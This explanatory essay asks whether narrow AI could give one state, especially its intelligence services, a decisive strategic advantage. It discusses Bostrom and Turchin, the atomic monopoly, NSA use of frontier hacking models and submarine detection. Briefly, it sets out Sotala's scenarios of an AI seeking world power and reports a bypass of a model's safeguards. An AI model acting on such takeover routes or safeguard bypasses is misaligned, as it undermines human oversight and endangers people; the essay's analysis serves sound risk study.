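# Could narrow AI give one state a decisive lead, and what would that do to the power of its intelligence services?

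## What counts as a decisive lead, and what is narrow AI?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outthink people in every field. He asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future, and writers on security now ask the same about states. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin argued that a state could gain such a lead with narrow AI, meaning systems that are strong in a limited set of tasks, contrary to the usual assumption that it would take a superintelligent machine. He thought this was most likely to happen in a secret intelligence service. If he is right, the lead would first belong to people who work in secret, which raises the question of who could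 check them.

### Decisive and major advantages

Bostrom defined a decisive lead as one that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A state that outspends its rivals, spies better and wins most of its wars still falls short of that. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a state might hold such a lead for years and never use it.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, his own summary of a 2018 paper, Kaj Sotala thought Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage was too strict for people worried about catastrophe. An AI could kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed bid for power without ever having had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. Sotala therefore added a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines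 catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being across the globe, with ten million or more deaths.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that retells Bostrom's chapter, describes an imaginary country that could disarm every other by flipping a switch, without killing anyone or destroying anything. That country would have a decisive advantage. A large nuclear arsenal gives a state a major advantage, but not a decisive one. Sotala points out that whoever controls such an arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Several states have had this power for decades, yet none of them can give orders to the others.

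A decisive advantage compares its holder with every rival, while a major advantage describes only how much harm the holder could do, so even a fairly weak state can have one. Turchin treats them more like two levels on the same scale. He describes the decisive kind as overwhelmingly stronger, says at one point that it requires superintelligence, and puts most of his own routes in the major category. Sotala argued instead that an AI would need only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, such as skill in cyberwarfare or in manipulating people, although he was writing about general AI. In one of his scenarios, a company reaches world dominance by following the advice of a strategy program that has those capabilities and little else. The distinction matters for Turchin's thesis because evidence that narrow AI could cause a disaster is not evidence that it could put one state in charge of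 the world.

### The American atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic weapons is the one decent historical test of Bostrom's definition, and he used it himself. It lasted a little over four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

The arsenal behind it was tiny. The Department of Energy (1993) counts two bombs in 1945 and fifty in 1948. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released these official figures only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard compendium of American statistics, gives higher numbers. The official count is probably safer to use, but the argument below holds with either.

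Moscow had a fair idea of the total. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book, credits Fuchs with revealing how few bombs there were.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner | Known in Moscow, Carnegie Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
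| 1945 | 2 | 6 | no figure |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 56 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | no figure |

The rough size of the figures in the last column matters more than their exact values. Soviet leaders knew that they faced dozens of bombs at most. Americans outside a small circle, apparently including most of Congress, did not know even that. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints the passage.

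The US nuclear monopoly did not turn into domination, in large part because the US had too few bombs. About a month after Hiroshima, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. On both counts in the table, the stockpile passed 123 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The Soviet Union could also withstand enormous losses. Holloway, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), describes a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people, with European Russia in ruins, and that still made the bomb "Problem Number One". By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

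Washington also had no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions, according to Carnegie Quarterly, though some in the West called it a "master card" for negotiations over Eastern Europe. Stalin still expected threats and decided to show that they would not work. His negotiators took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe, and put atomic energy at the bottom of the agenda to look unconcerned. In mid-1948, while the United States was still the only nuclear power, he blockaded Berlin, which American troops helped to occupy.

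Bostrom thought that the United States might have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Dialogue Review sets out the two courses he described. Washington could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or carried out a first strike against any Soviet nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for something of the kind. Alternatively, Washington could have given up its nuclear monopoly in return for a strong international authority. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed a version of this in which the great powers had no veto on nuclear matters, and Stalin turned it down because the American side could outvote him.

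The violent course needed an arsenal that did not exist and a government willing to kill on a scale that Bostrom thought almost unthinkable. It also needed time, and even perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly by only two or three years. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any help from spies. A crash programme of bomb-building from 1946 might have made a difference, but for most of the time it lasted, the monopoly was at best an opportunity to build a decisive advantage. It barely met Sotala's test of ten million deaths. If each bomb killed roughly a hundred thousand people, as at Hiroshima, fifty bombs would have killed about five million, and the stockpile became large enough to kill ten million only around 1949.

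Historians disagree about what the bomb achieved. Holloway thinks it mostly backfired. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* he says that Stalin saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union, and in his book he argues that Soviet defiance and the breakdown in cooperation that followed helped to bring on the Cold War. Gar Alperovitz and other revisionists put more of the responsibility on Washington, arguing that the bomb gave American leaders the confidence for a diplomatic offensive in Europe and Asia. Truman's behaviour at the Potsdam summit gives this some support. According to a book review in American Scientist, he felt empowered by news of the first test and gave Stalin only a hint of it. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko place little blame on either Truman or Stalin. According to the summary in Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of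 the Cold War*, they think the bomb itself was the most important factor and that the obstacles to an agreement would have remained whatever the leaders had done. Holloway comes close to this view when he judges that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him everything.

*The Foundations of a New World Order* argues that the United States gained more from nuclear weapons, which powerfully shaped how American elites imagined, built and sustained the postwar order. This is compatible with Holloway's account. A weapon may help a state organise much of the world yet fail to sway its main rival, and Bostrom's definition requires swaying that rival.

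### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is AI that people use for a limited set of tasks, such as recognising faces, breaking codes or ranking threats, and that performs those tasks well. Turchin adds that its power comes more from access to large amounts of data and other resources than from its intelligence. His favourite precedent is the "bombe", the electro-mechanical machine that Alan Turing built to generate and test guesses about the German Enigma cipher. It is a stretch to call the bombe AI, but it did one job far faster than people could, was useless for anything else and, according to Turchin, gave the Allies information dominance over their enemies.

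General AI can do a much wider range of tasks than narrow AI. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts commonly use the term for systems that could automate most of the tasks people perform. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or, on some accounts, humanity's combined intelligence.

People used to distinguish narrow AI from general AI by whether a system could switch tasks. Sotala wrote in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that a narrow system often needs major modifications or a complete redesign before it can do something new. A face recogniser, for example, cannot translate Russian. That test no longer separates narrow from general AI among the systems that matter. A general-purpose model, the kind behind today's chatbots, can translate an intercepted call, summarise a thousand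 reports or write a computer program, and it needs only a new instruction to switch between them. Intelligence services now use such models for narrow tasks like these, so "narrow" has come to describe how a system is used as much as the system itself.

Turchin wrote before this change, but part of his argument still holds. His central claim was that a state far enough ahead in a few tasks, such as codebreaking or locating enemy weapons, might gain a great deal without a machine that could do everything. That claim does not depend on how engineers build the system, and if anything it is easier to believe now, since one model can do several of those tasks. His concession also still holds. He expected that a decisive advantage would take several kinds of narrow AI working together, and that it might last no more than a year.

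Turchin's claim about safety is even weaker. He wanted a limited AI that could police the world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and he thought people could control it because it would lack general intelligence. But a general-purpose model given a narrow task still has general intelligence. Only its instructions and access keep it narrow, and its operators can change both quickly. Turchin also hoped that narrow AI would arrive first and hold general AI back. But if the best tool for a narrow job is the most general model available, a service that wants to lead has a reason to push general AI forward.

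### What an intelligence service does

An intelligence service is a state body that collects and analyses information in secret and may also act covertly. Collection means getting information from human agents, satellites, or intercepted communications and other electronic signals (signals intelligence). Analysts work out what the information means and whether to believe it. Warning means telling leaders, early enough to be useful, that an attack or other serious threat is coming. In covert action, the service tries to change events while hiding its government's part in them. Turchin cites the malicious software Stuxnet as an example of a cyberweapon used to disarm an enemy.

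An intelligence service can do one of these jobs well and fail at another, as the Soviet bomb project shows. In the interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway explains that a British committee concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was possible with about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed the committee's report to an intelligence officer at the Soviet embassy, and it reached Moscow by October. The collection was superb, but nothing was done with the report. The German army was closing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the intelligence services and the police, suspected a trap because the material from his British spies was too good.

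The physicist Igor Kurchatov did not see the report until late in 1942. He judged at once that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. By then Stalin had approved a small project, partly because of other information about German work, but he ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima, nearly four years after the theft. More stolen documents would not have shortened the delay much, because it depended on whether Beria trusted the intelligence he had and on the other threats the country faced.

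The tasks AI might do for such a service can be similarly divided into surveillance, prediction and action. Surveillance records what people do or have done. Prediction estimates what they will do next, and it can be wrong even when every record is accurate. Action is what the state does in response, some of which can't be undone. Suppose cameras identify a man at a railway station, a program lists him as a likely attacker, and the police arrest him. The program may be wrong about him even if the cameras identified him correctly. Turchin's "AI police" would have to watch potential attackers, foresee what they will do and stop them in time, so success at surveillance is little evidence that the system could do the other two.

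## Why might an intelligence service be the first to gain such a lead?

Turchin thought an intelligence service would probably get there first, because it already collects the data that narrow AI needs and already works in secret for a powerful state. He named two likely places for this to happen: the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and the Chinese government. His argument in *Narrow AI Nanny* comes down to five premises:

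1. AI that does not improve itself can still give a state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The key form of that advantage is informational dominance, Turchin's term for knowing nearly all of a rival's secrets while keeping one's own. It also lets a state know that it is ahead.
3. A nuclear superpower wants to dominate the world, or at least to stop anyone else from doing so.
4. Its secret services have more data, money, secrecy and state power to draw on than any company.
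5. Those services can use whatever outside researchers publish and have no duty to publish anything themselves, so they will always be ahead of public knowledge.

Turchin's argument centres on intelligence services because it depends on informational dominance. He worried that a state could have a decisive lead without realising it, because its rivals can be vague about their own strength. In 1947, for example, two years before its first test, the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. A state would therefore need to find out how advanced its rivals' programmes were before it dared to use its lead, which is an intelligence service's job.

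Turchin was also arguing against a view he recalls from the 2000s. People at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, thought governments were too stupid to understand what AI could become, and expected a small private company to build the first superintelligent machine. Turchin was right that governments would take an interest, but private companies still built the most capable models, and those companies grew large. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, at $965 billion. Turchin's claims that intelligence services have more resources than companies and are always ahead of them therefore need the closest look.

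### Mennen's conditions

In the usual story about dangerous AI, a machine improves itself repeatedly until nobody can compete with it. Turchin relied mainly on Alex Mennen's 2017 writing for the possibility of a lead without this process. In Turchin's summary, the AI would have to be better at taking over the world than at programming other AIs, or be able to build a more capable successor but refrain, perhaps because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. It would also need an advantage over other AIs and states, not just over unaided people. Mennen added that such an AI would be easier to align with people's goals, partly because those goals would be easy to monitor.

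Mennen was thinking of an AI that acts for itself, while Turchin's AI is a tool that officials use, which changes how much each condition matters. Whether the AI would refrain from building a successor hardly matters if its owners make that decision. Being ahead of other AIs still matters at least as much, because a rival state may have a similar tool. Turchin expected a small advantage to produce a slow rise to power and probably leave several powers in place.

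The first condition is harder to meet now than it looked in 2018. The models that worry governments most are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model with that skill is probably also good at writing software, including the programs used to train the next model. If so, the company that currently has the best hacking tool also has the best tool for building its replacement.

### Turchin's routes to a lead

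Turchin listed many ways in which narrow AI might put a state ahead. The main ones are these:

- In nuclear planning, AI would find a way to win a nuclear war with little damage to anyone else, much as a program finds a way to win at Go.
- In codebreaking, AI, perhaps with quantum computers, would let one side read everything the other encrypts.
- Cyberweapons would lie hidden in a rival's infrastructure, military communications or nuclear control systems until the attacker needed them.
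- A world simulation would use data about people and countries to predict what they will do, and the state with the better simulation would win.
- In manufacturing, AI would help a state to make cheaper and deadlier missiles and drones in large numbers.
- In mass persuasion, targeted advertisements and false stories would influence people in rival countries.

He also mentions biological weapons, self-replicating machines too small to see, and spying robots the size of a grain of salt. He gives each a line or two, and it is hard to say much about them.

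Turchin doubted that anyone could play nuclear strategy like a board game, because the world is chaotic and he thought a perfect model of it was unlikely without general AI. Nuclear powers also hide some of their most important forces, whereas both players in Go can see the whole board. A planner that did not know where the missiles were could not do much, which is another reason why Turchin put information first.

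Intelligence services are well placed to take only some of the routes to such a lead. Agencies like the NSA already work on codebreaking and cyberweapons, and they collect the kind of data a world simulation would need. A lead in manufacturing would depend on industry. Anyone with data and an advertising budget can attempt mass persuasion, and Turchin's main example of it was a private company.

Turchin thought a decisive advantage would require combining several routes. That would take a very large project with money, talented people and someone to coordinate the parts. He thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination for it, and considered Russia and Israel possible but less likely candidates.

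### The Cambridge Analytica example

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles to target voters. Turchin first says only that it "supposedly" contributed to the result of the 2016 American presidential election, but later says that Russian oligarchs hired the company to manipulate elections in the United States and Britain, and that "in some sense, a world takeover using AI has already happened".

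The results of a long investigation by the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, which she reported to Parliament in October 2020, give this little support. Her office seized Cambridge Analytica's servers and found that the company had bought a great deal of commercial data about American voters and combined it with the Facebook data, but had analysed it mostly with widely available tools. The company's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some of its staff worried that their bosses were exaggerating its influence. Denham also concluded that the company had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, and she found no further evidence on the servers of Russian involvement.

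Denham's findings show that the company had no special lead in AI. Its rivals could have bought similar data and used similar tools. The findings do not prove that the advertisements had no effect, because Denham was enforcing data protection law and did not measure whether they changed anyone's vote. Mass persuasion may still become a route to power as AI improves, but Turchin's example is not evidence that it already has.

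### The old lead in cryptography

Cryptography is the best evidence that secret services can stay ahead of everyone else. Turchin says only that government organisations have used other people's openness to dominate the field, but the history supports him. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970. This method lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, four years before three American academics announced theirs, and GCHQ kept both secret until 1997. The NSA also knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, well over a decade before academics published it around 1990.

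It isn't clear that this kind of lead can carry over to AI. A cryptographic breakthrough may need only a few brilliant mathematicians, and the NSA employs many. A leading AI model also needs enormous numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and engineers who have built one before, and a data centre is much harder to hide than a theorem. Turchin's point about open research has weakened too, because AI companies now keep many of their best methods secret. A service could read every published paper and still not know how to build their models.

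Companies have also started to make discoveries in cryptography. On December 2, 2026, the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The agency told operators of national security systems to upgrade their encryption, and to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same week, Anthropic said it had found a method that future quantum computers could use against even the newer encryption designed to resist them, though this is still largely hypothetical.

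Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. It might have kept them secret to use against foreign governments, as it has kept other discoveries secret. If it did know, it has now lost some of the benefit, because several companies also know and the government is urging everyone to fix the weaknesses.

### How the NSA gained and lost Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about forty organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using it, citing two unnamed sources who did not make clear what the agency was using it for. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said the next day that it could not immediately verify this. The news was surprising because the Defense Department, which oversees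 the NSA, was in a contract dispute with Anthropic and had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

Other parts of the government were still waiting for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 16 that the White House was discussing access to the model with Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, was not on Anthropic's list. A private company was therefore deciding which parts of its own government could use one of the most powerful hacking tools.

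Reports that the NSA was using Mythos to attack others appeared in early June. Semafor said the agency was "reportedly" using the model for hacking. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, repeated a claim that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Small Wars Journal considered any use in offensive missions unconfirmed. In August, current and former officials gave the New York Times a more limited account. They said the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Looking for weaknesses in foreign networks may be preparation for an attack, but it does not prove that the NSA carried one out.

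The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation came from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In June he said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "in hours". According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), an unnamed American official later told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the NSA had authorised testers to use Mythos to find weak points in internal networks. In both accounts, the NSA used Mythos, but neither shows that it did so against a foreign state.

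Then the agency lost some of its access. On June 12 the Trump administration restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to PBS, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had warned the White House that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reported another reason from an unnamed source, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user.

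A week later, on June 19, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos, two unnamed people told Defense One. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The administration later lifted the restrictions, and by late August Defense One was describing the loss as temporary.

Defense One reported that losing Mythos 5 could disrupt at least some of the NSA's work. This is hard to reconcile with Turchin's claim that a secret service would always be ahead, because the loss would hardly have mattered if the NSA had a better model of its own. The NSA's own government had caused the problem, so being part of a powerful state did not protect the agency.

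### Money, chips and secrecy

In May 2026 American intelligence agencies could not get enough chips to run AI models built by others, although Turchin had expected a superpower to have "almost unlimited money" for a secret AI project. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes a secret request for $9 billion to address the shortage. Current and former officials said that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required an advanced Nvidia chip that their classified networks lacked. The agencies had not set aside enough money for the facilities in earlier years.

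The request was nearly as large as the NSA's annual budget, which Turchin estimated at about $10 billion from older figures. Congress still had to approve the request, so the administration moved $800 million from elsewhere to buy computing capacity sooner. Amazon's cloud runs most of the agencies' classified AI models. The company had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services the year before.

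Secrecy made the shortage worse. The classified networks never connect to the public internet and run in physically separate data centres with stricter security. Companies cannot upgrade these data centres quickly. The agencies could do some work on ordinary networks, but former officials said this risked exposing classified information. Turchin counted secrecy among a service's advantages, and it does hide what the service is doing, but it can also leave the service with older equipment than a bank or a software company has.

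A service might still have a powerful AI that nobody outside knows about. Turchin thought it was useless to look for the most serious projects in public sources because governments would keep them secret. That makes his claim hard to test, but such a project would need huge numbers of chips, and the agencies were short of them. His own examples also suggest that a company might gain the lead first. He said an AI capable of giving a state a decisive advantage might look much like the software of Palantir, a company whose programs search large databases for hidden connections between people.

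In May, General Rudd set up a task force to bring commercial models to the most highly classified NSA and Pentagon networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites unnamed sources in Politico. Much of the technical expertise would come from the NSA's AI security centre. The NSA calls itself a leader in the field and promises to remain one. It may well lead in protecting AI systems, the centre's main business, but the task force was set up to deploy models that companies had built.

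### Early access to new models

The agencies' best hope of staying ahead may be to see new models before others do. In May Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The main government body for testing models was then the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which agreed with Microsoft, Google and xAI on May 5 to examine their models before release. It had already completed more than forty evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. But the analyst Jessica Ji said in Gold (2026), *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government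 test their AI models*, that the centre had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies.

An executive order in June made the NSA's director responsible for deciding, after consulting CISA and other offices, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order forbids officials to turn this voluntary arrangement into a compulsory licensing system. A separate directive told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to avoid depending on one supplier.

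On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he did not say which models the agency already used or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean anything from using a model on the company's computers to running a copy inside a government network. The company can switch off the first much more easily than the second.

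Thirty days would be a useful head start for finding weaknesses in foreign networks or repairing American ones, but as a decisive advantage it would be very short. The company that built the model would also have had it longer than the agency.

The White House has told developers that the programme will not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models offer the NSA and every other intelligence service more independence, because no supplier can withdraw a copy that an agency runs on its own machines. In June, Semafor estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so they would help a service to keep up but probably not to get ahead.

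### Would a Chinese service have an easier time?

In 2018, Turchin suspected that China might overtake the United States. He thought politics was hindering the United States: the Trump administration was fighting with other branches of government, Edward Snowden's leaks had made the public angry about surveillance, and Google employees were campaigning against military work. China had more centralised power and a more structured relationship between the state and private companies. His example was SenseTime, a Chinese company whose face recognition system held data on hundreds of millions of faces.

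China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Since 2021, China has also required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. The United States can force communications companies to help with certain kinds of surveillance, but it has had to bargain with AI companies for their models. For instance, a contract that Anthropic and the government were finalising in May would bar the NSA from using the company's AI on Americans' data.

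The US government can also disrupt an AI company's business, as it did to Anthropic with a letter, according to Fortune. But American companies can challenge the government in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked part of its action against Anthropic in a contract dispute. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse an intelligence service, so Chinese officials are less likely to lose a useful model because of a disagreement with its supplier.

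However, power over companies is only as useful as what those companies have. American export rules keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the kind US agencies were struggling to obtain, out of China. If a group linked to China did get into Mythos 5, it presumably thought the American model was worth the effort. A Chinese service may find it easier to take what its own industry makes, while an American service is closer to the companies that make the best models. Turchin's argument depends on one country having both advantages, and neither clearly does.

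### What the agencies still have

Intelligence agencies still have data that no company can buy. They can intercept foreign communications, run satellites and recruit human agents, and the law lets them do things abroad that would put a company's employees in prison. AI makes the material they collect more useful. The New York Times found that AI was particularly valuable for spotting intercepts that analysts had overlooked. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the NSA wanted more help of this kind. The agency's cybersecurity chief said AI would make work that now takes days or weeks go much faster.

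Companies have the best models, most of the engineers who can build them and much of the computing power. They also decide whom to supply, at least until a government intervenes. Turchin expected a secret service to have more of these resources than anyone else, but in 2026 the NSA was asking for them.

Part of his argument still holds. He argued that an AI no better than a civilian one could do much more for a nuclear superpower, which would combine it with its sensors, secret data and other programmes. An agency using a model built by someone else could therefore learn things about a rival that the model's maker never could. It might be the first to approach informational dominance, even if it had no lead in AI.

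Such a lead would be less secure than the one Turchin imagined, because the supplier would know roughly what the agency's AI could do and could sell the same model to others. Anthropic expected tools comparable to its Mythos model to become widely available within six to 24 months. After that, the agency would have to rely on its data and what it had learned in the meantime.

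## Could AI find the nuclear forces that a rival hides?

An agency that knew almost everything about a rival would still not control it if the rival could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A country's second-strike force is the nuclear weapons it could still fire after a first attack. A counterforce strike is an attempt to destroy those weapons before they can be used. The United States could not dominate Moscow even during its atomic monopoly, when it faced no second-strike force. Today Russia and China both have such a force, which makes it much harder for a lead in hacking, drones or spying to become decisive.

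Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy wrote about this in Foreign Affairs and discussed it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. Washington still can't make Russia's leaders give up things they care about enough, such as territory or their own hold on power. They can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, and willingness to run that risk matters more than strength in these contests.

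Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's infrastructure would give a state "subnuclear dominance", but that only upsetting the nuclear balance would give it a "strategic monopoly". A strategic monopoly is close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive advantage. Their candidates for upsetting that balance include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, and a defence that stops any missiles fired in reply. Lalwani adds an attack on the networks that carry launch orders.

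Finding hidden weapons is largely intelligence work, so this is also where the kind of secret service Turchin had in mind could matter most.

### Better aim and better sensors

Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, and building so many that some would survive an attack. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that silos and hiding places no longer protect them as well as they once did.

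Their case is strongest for silos. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary for the Belfer Center, says a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Better accuracy also lets planners aim several warheads at one silo, because fewer of them miss. A warhead that misses can explode and destroy the next one on its way in, while one that fails in flight doesn't cause this problem. None of this depends on AI, because silos don't move and rivals already know where they are.

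AI matters more for hidden weapons. Lieber and Press argued that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing of their data were making nuclear forces harder to hide than ever before. They modelled how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could watch for mobile missiles. For submarines, they used Cold War evidence because navies keep current figures secret.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepted the trends but thought readers could overestimate how vulnerable these weapons are. He noted that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the North Korean results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. The submarine evidence shows how vulnerable Soviet boats once were, but it is a poor guide to modern ones.

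### Submarines

Submarines are hard to find mainly because seawater blocks radar. Searchers have to rely on sound, and the sea is noisy. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller, but usually reveals only the submarine's direction. Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes, but the submarine can hear the pulses from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echoes. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

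AI would most plausibly help by combining many weak clues. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar with readings from magnetic detectors, radar images of faint wakes, intercepted signals and reports from human agents. If three sensors err independently and each gives a false alarm at a given spot one time in a hundred, all three will do so together only one time in a million. But if each detects a real submarine only half the time, all three will detect it together only one time in eight. A good program would weigh the clues instead of requiring a detection from every sensor, but it would still have to trade missed submarines against false alarms.

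In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, calculated how long a search might take. He imagined ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in three million square kilometres of sea, his rough estimate of the area that either Russia's or China's fleet patrols. His assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each target is in and send two submarines there. They detect everything within ten kilometres, never have a false alarm, and meet no resistance.

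Each pair of hunters searches 400 square kilometres an hour, so it would take about 63 days to cover its area and find a submarine that stayed still. A moving submarine may slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it within *t* days is about 1 − e^(−*t*/63). The hunters have about a 95% chance of finding a given submarine within 180 days, but only a 77% chance of finding all five. Their chance of finding all five within 60 days is about 10%.

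The same formula shows roughly how much AI would have to help. If better processing doubled the distance at which the hunters could hear a submarine, the search time would fall from 180 days to 90. To have a 90% chance of finding all five within a day, the hunters would have to search about 240 times as fast. They would then have to follow each submarine until they had found the rest. Hunting the Russian and Chinese fleets at once would take twenty attack submarines, about two-fifths of those the US Navy had in 2022.

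American missile submarines are even harder to find because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick expects all three countries' submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least twenty years.

He also doubts that AI will favour the hunters. Neural networks can improve some detection tasks with enough training data, but published systems still do worse when the signal is faint. Conditions also vary widely. For example, background noise in the deep central South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between summer and winter. A country can use fixed sensors to record the noise in its own waters continuously and train its AI on the recordings, which an intruder cannot easily do.

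Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, where he judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He made order-of-magnitude estimates of what each proposed technology could detect, using the method set out in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. He found that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not solve the problems that currently limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large technical advances. Only AI applied to passive sonar looked useful, and the published results suggested gradual improvement.

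Other forecasts give submarines less chance of staying hidden. Gottemoeller (2021) argued that sensors everywhere, combined with the analysis of huge amounts of data, could let adversaries reliably detect even moving submarines and missiles. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that in the 2050s the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". Stefanick's and Sanchez's studies seem more convincing for the next twenty years, because they examine from how far away each kind of sensor can detect a submarine. But neither can rule out a sensor that nobody has thought of yet, perhaps one that AI helps to invent.

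Secrecy is a bigger problem for these forecasts, because a navy that had learned to find submarines would not publish the method. Still, Stefanick argues that any system able to watch American submarines across whole oceans would need so many active sensors that others would notice it. A secret breakthrough is easier to imagine if it came from software that improves existing sonar, or if it covered only a narrow strait.

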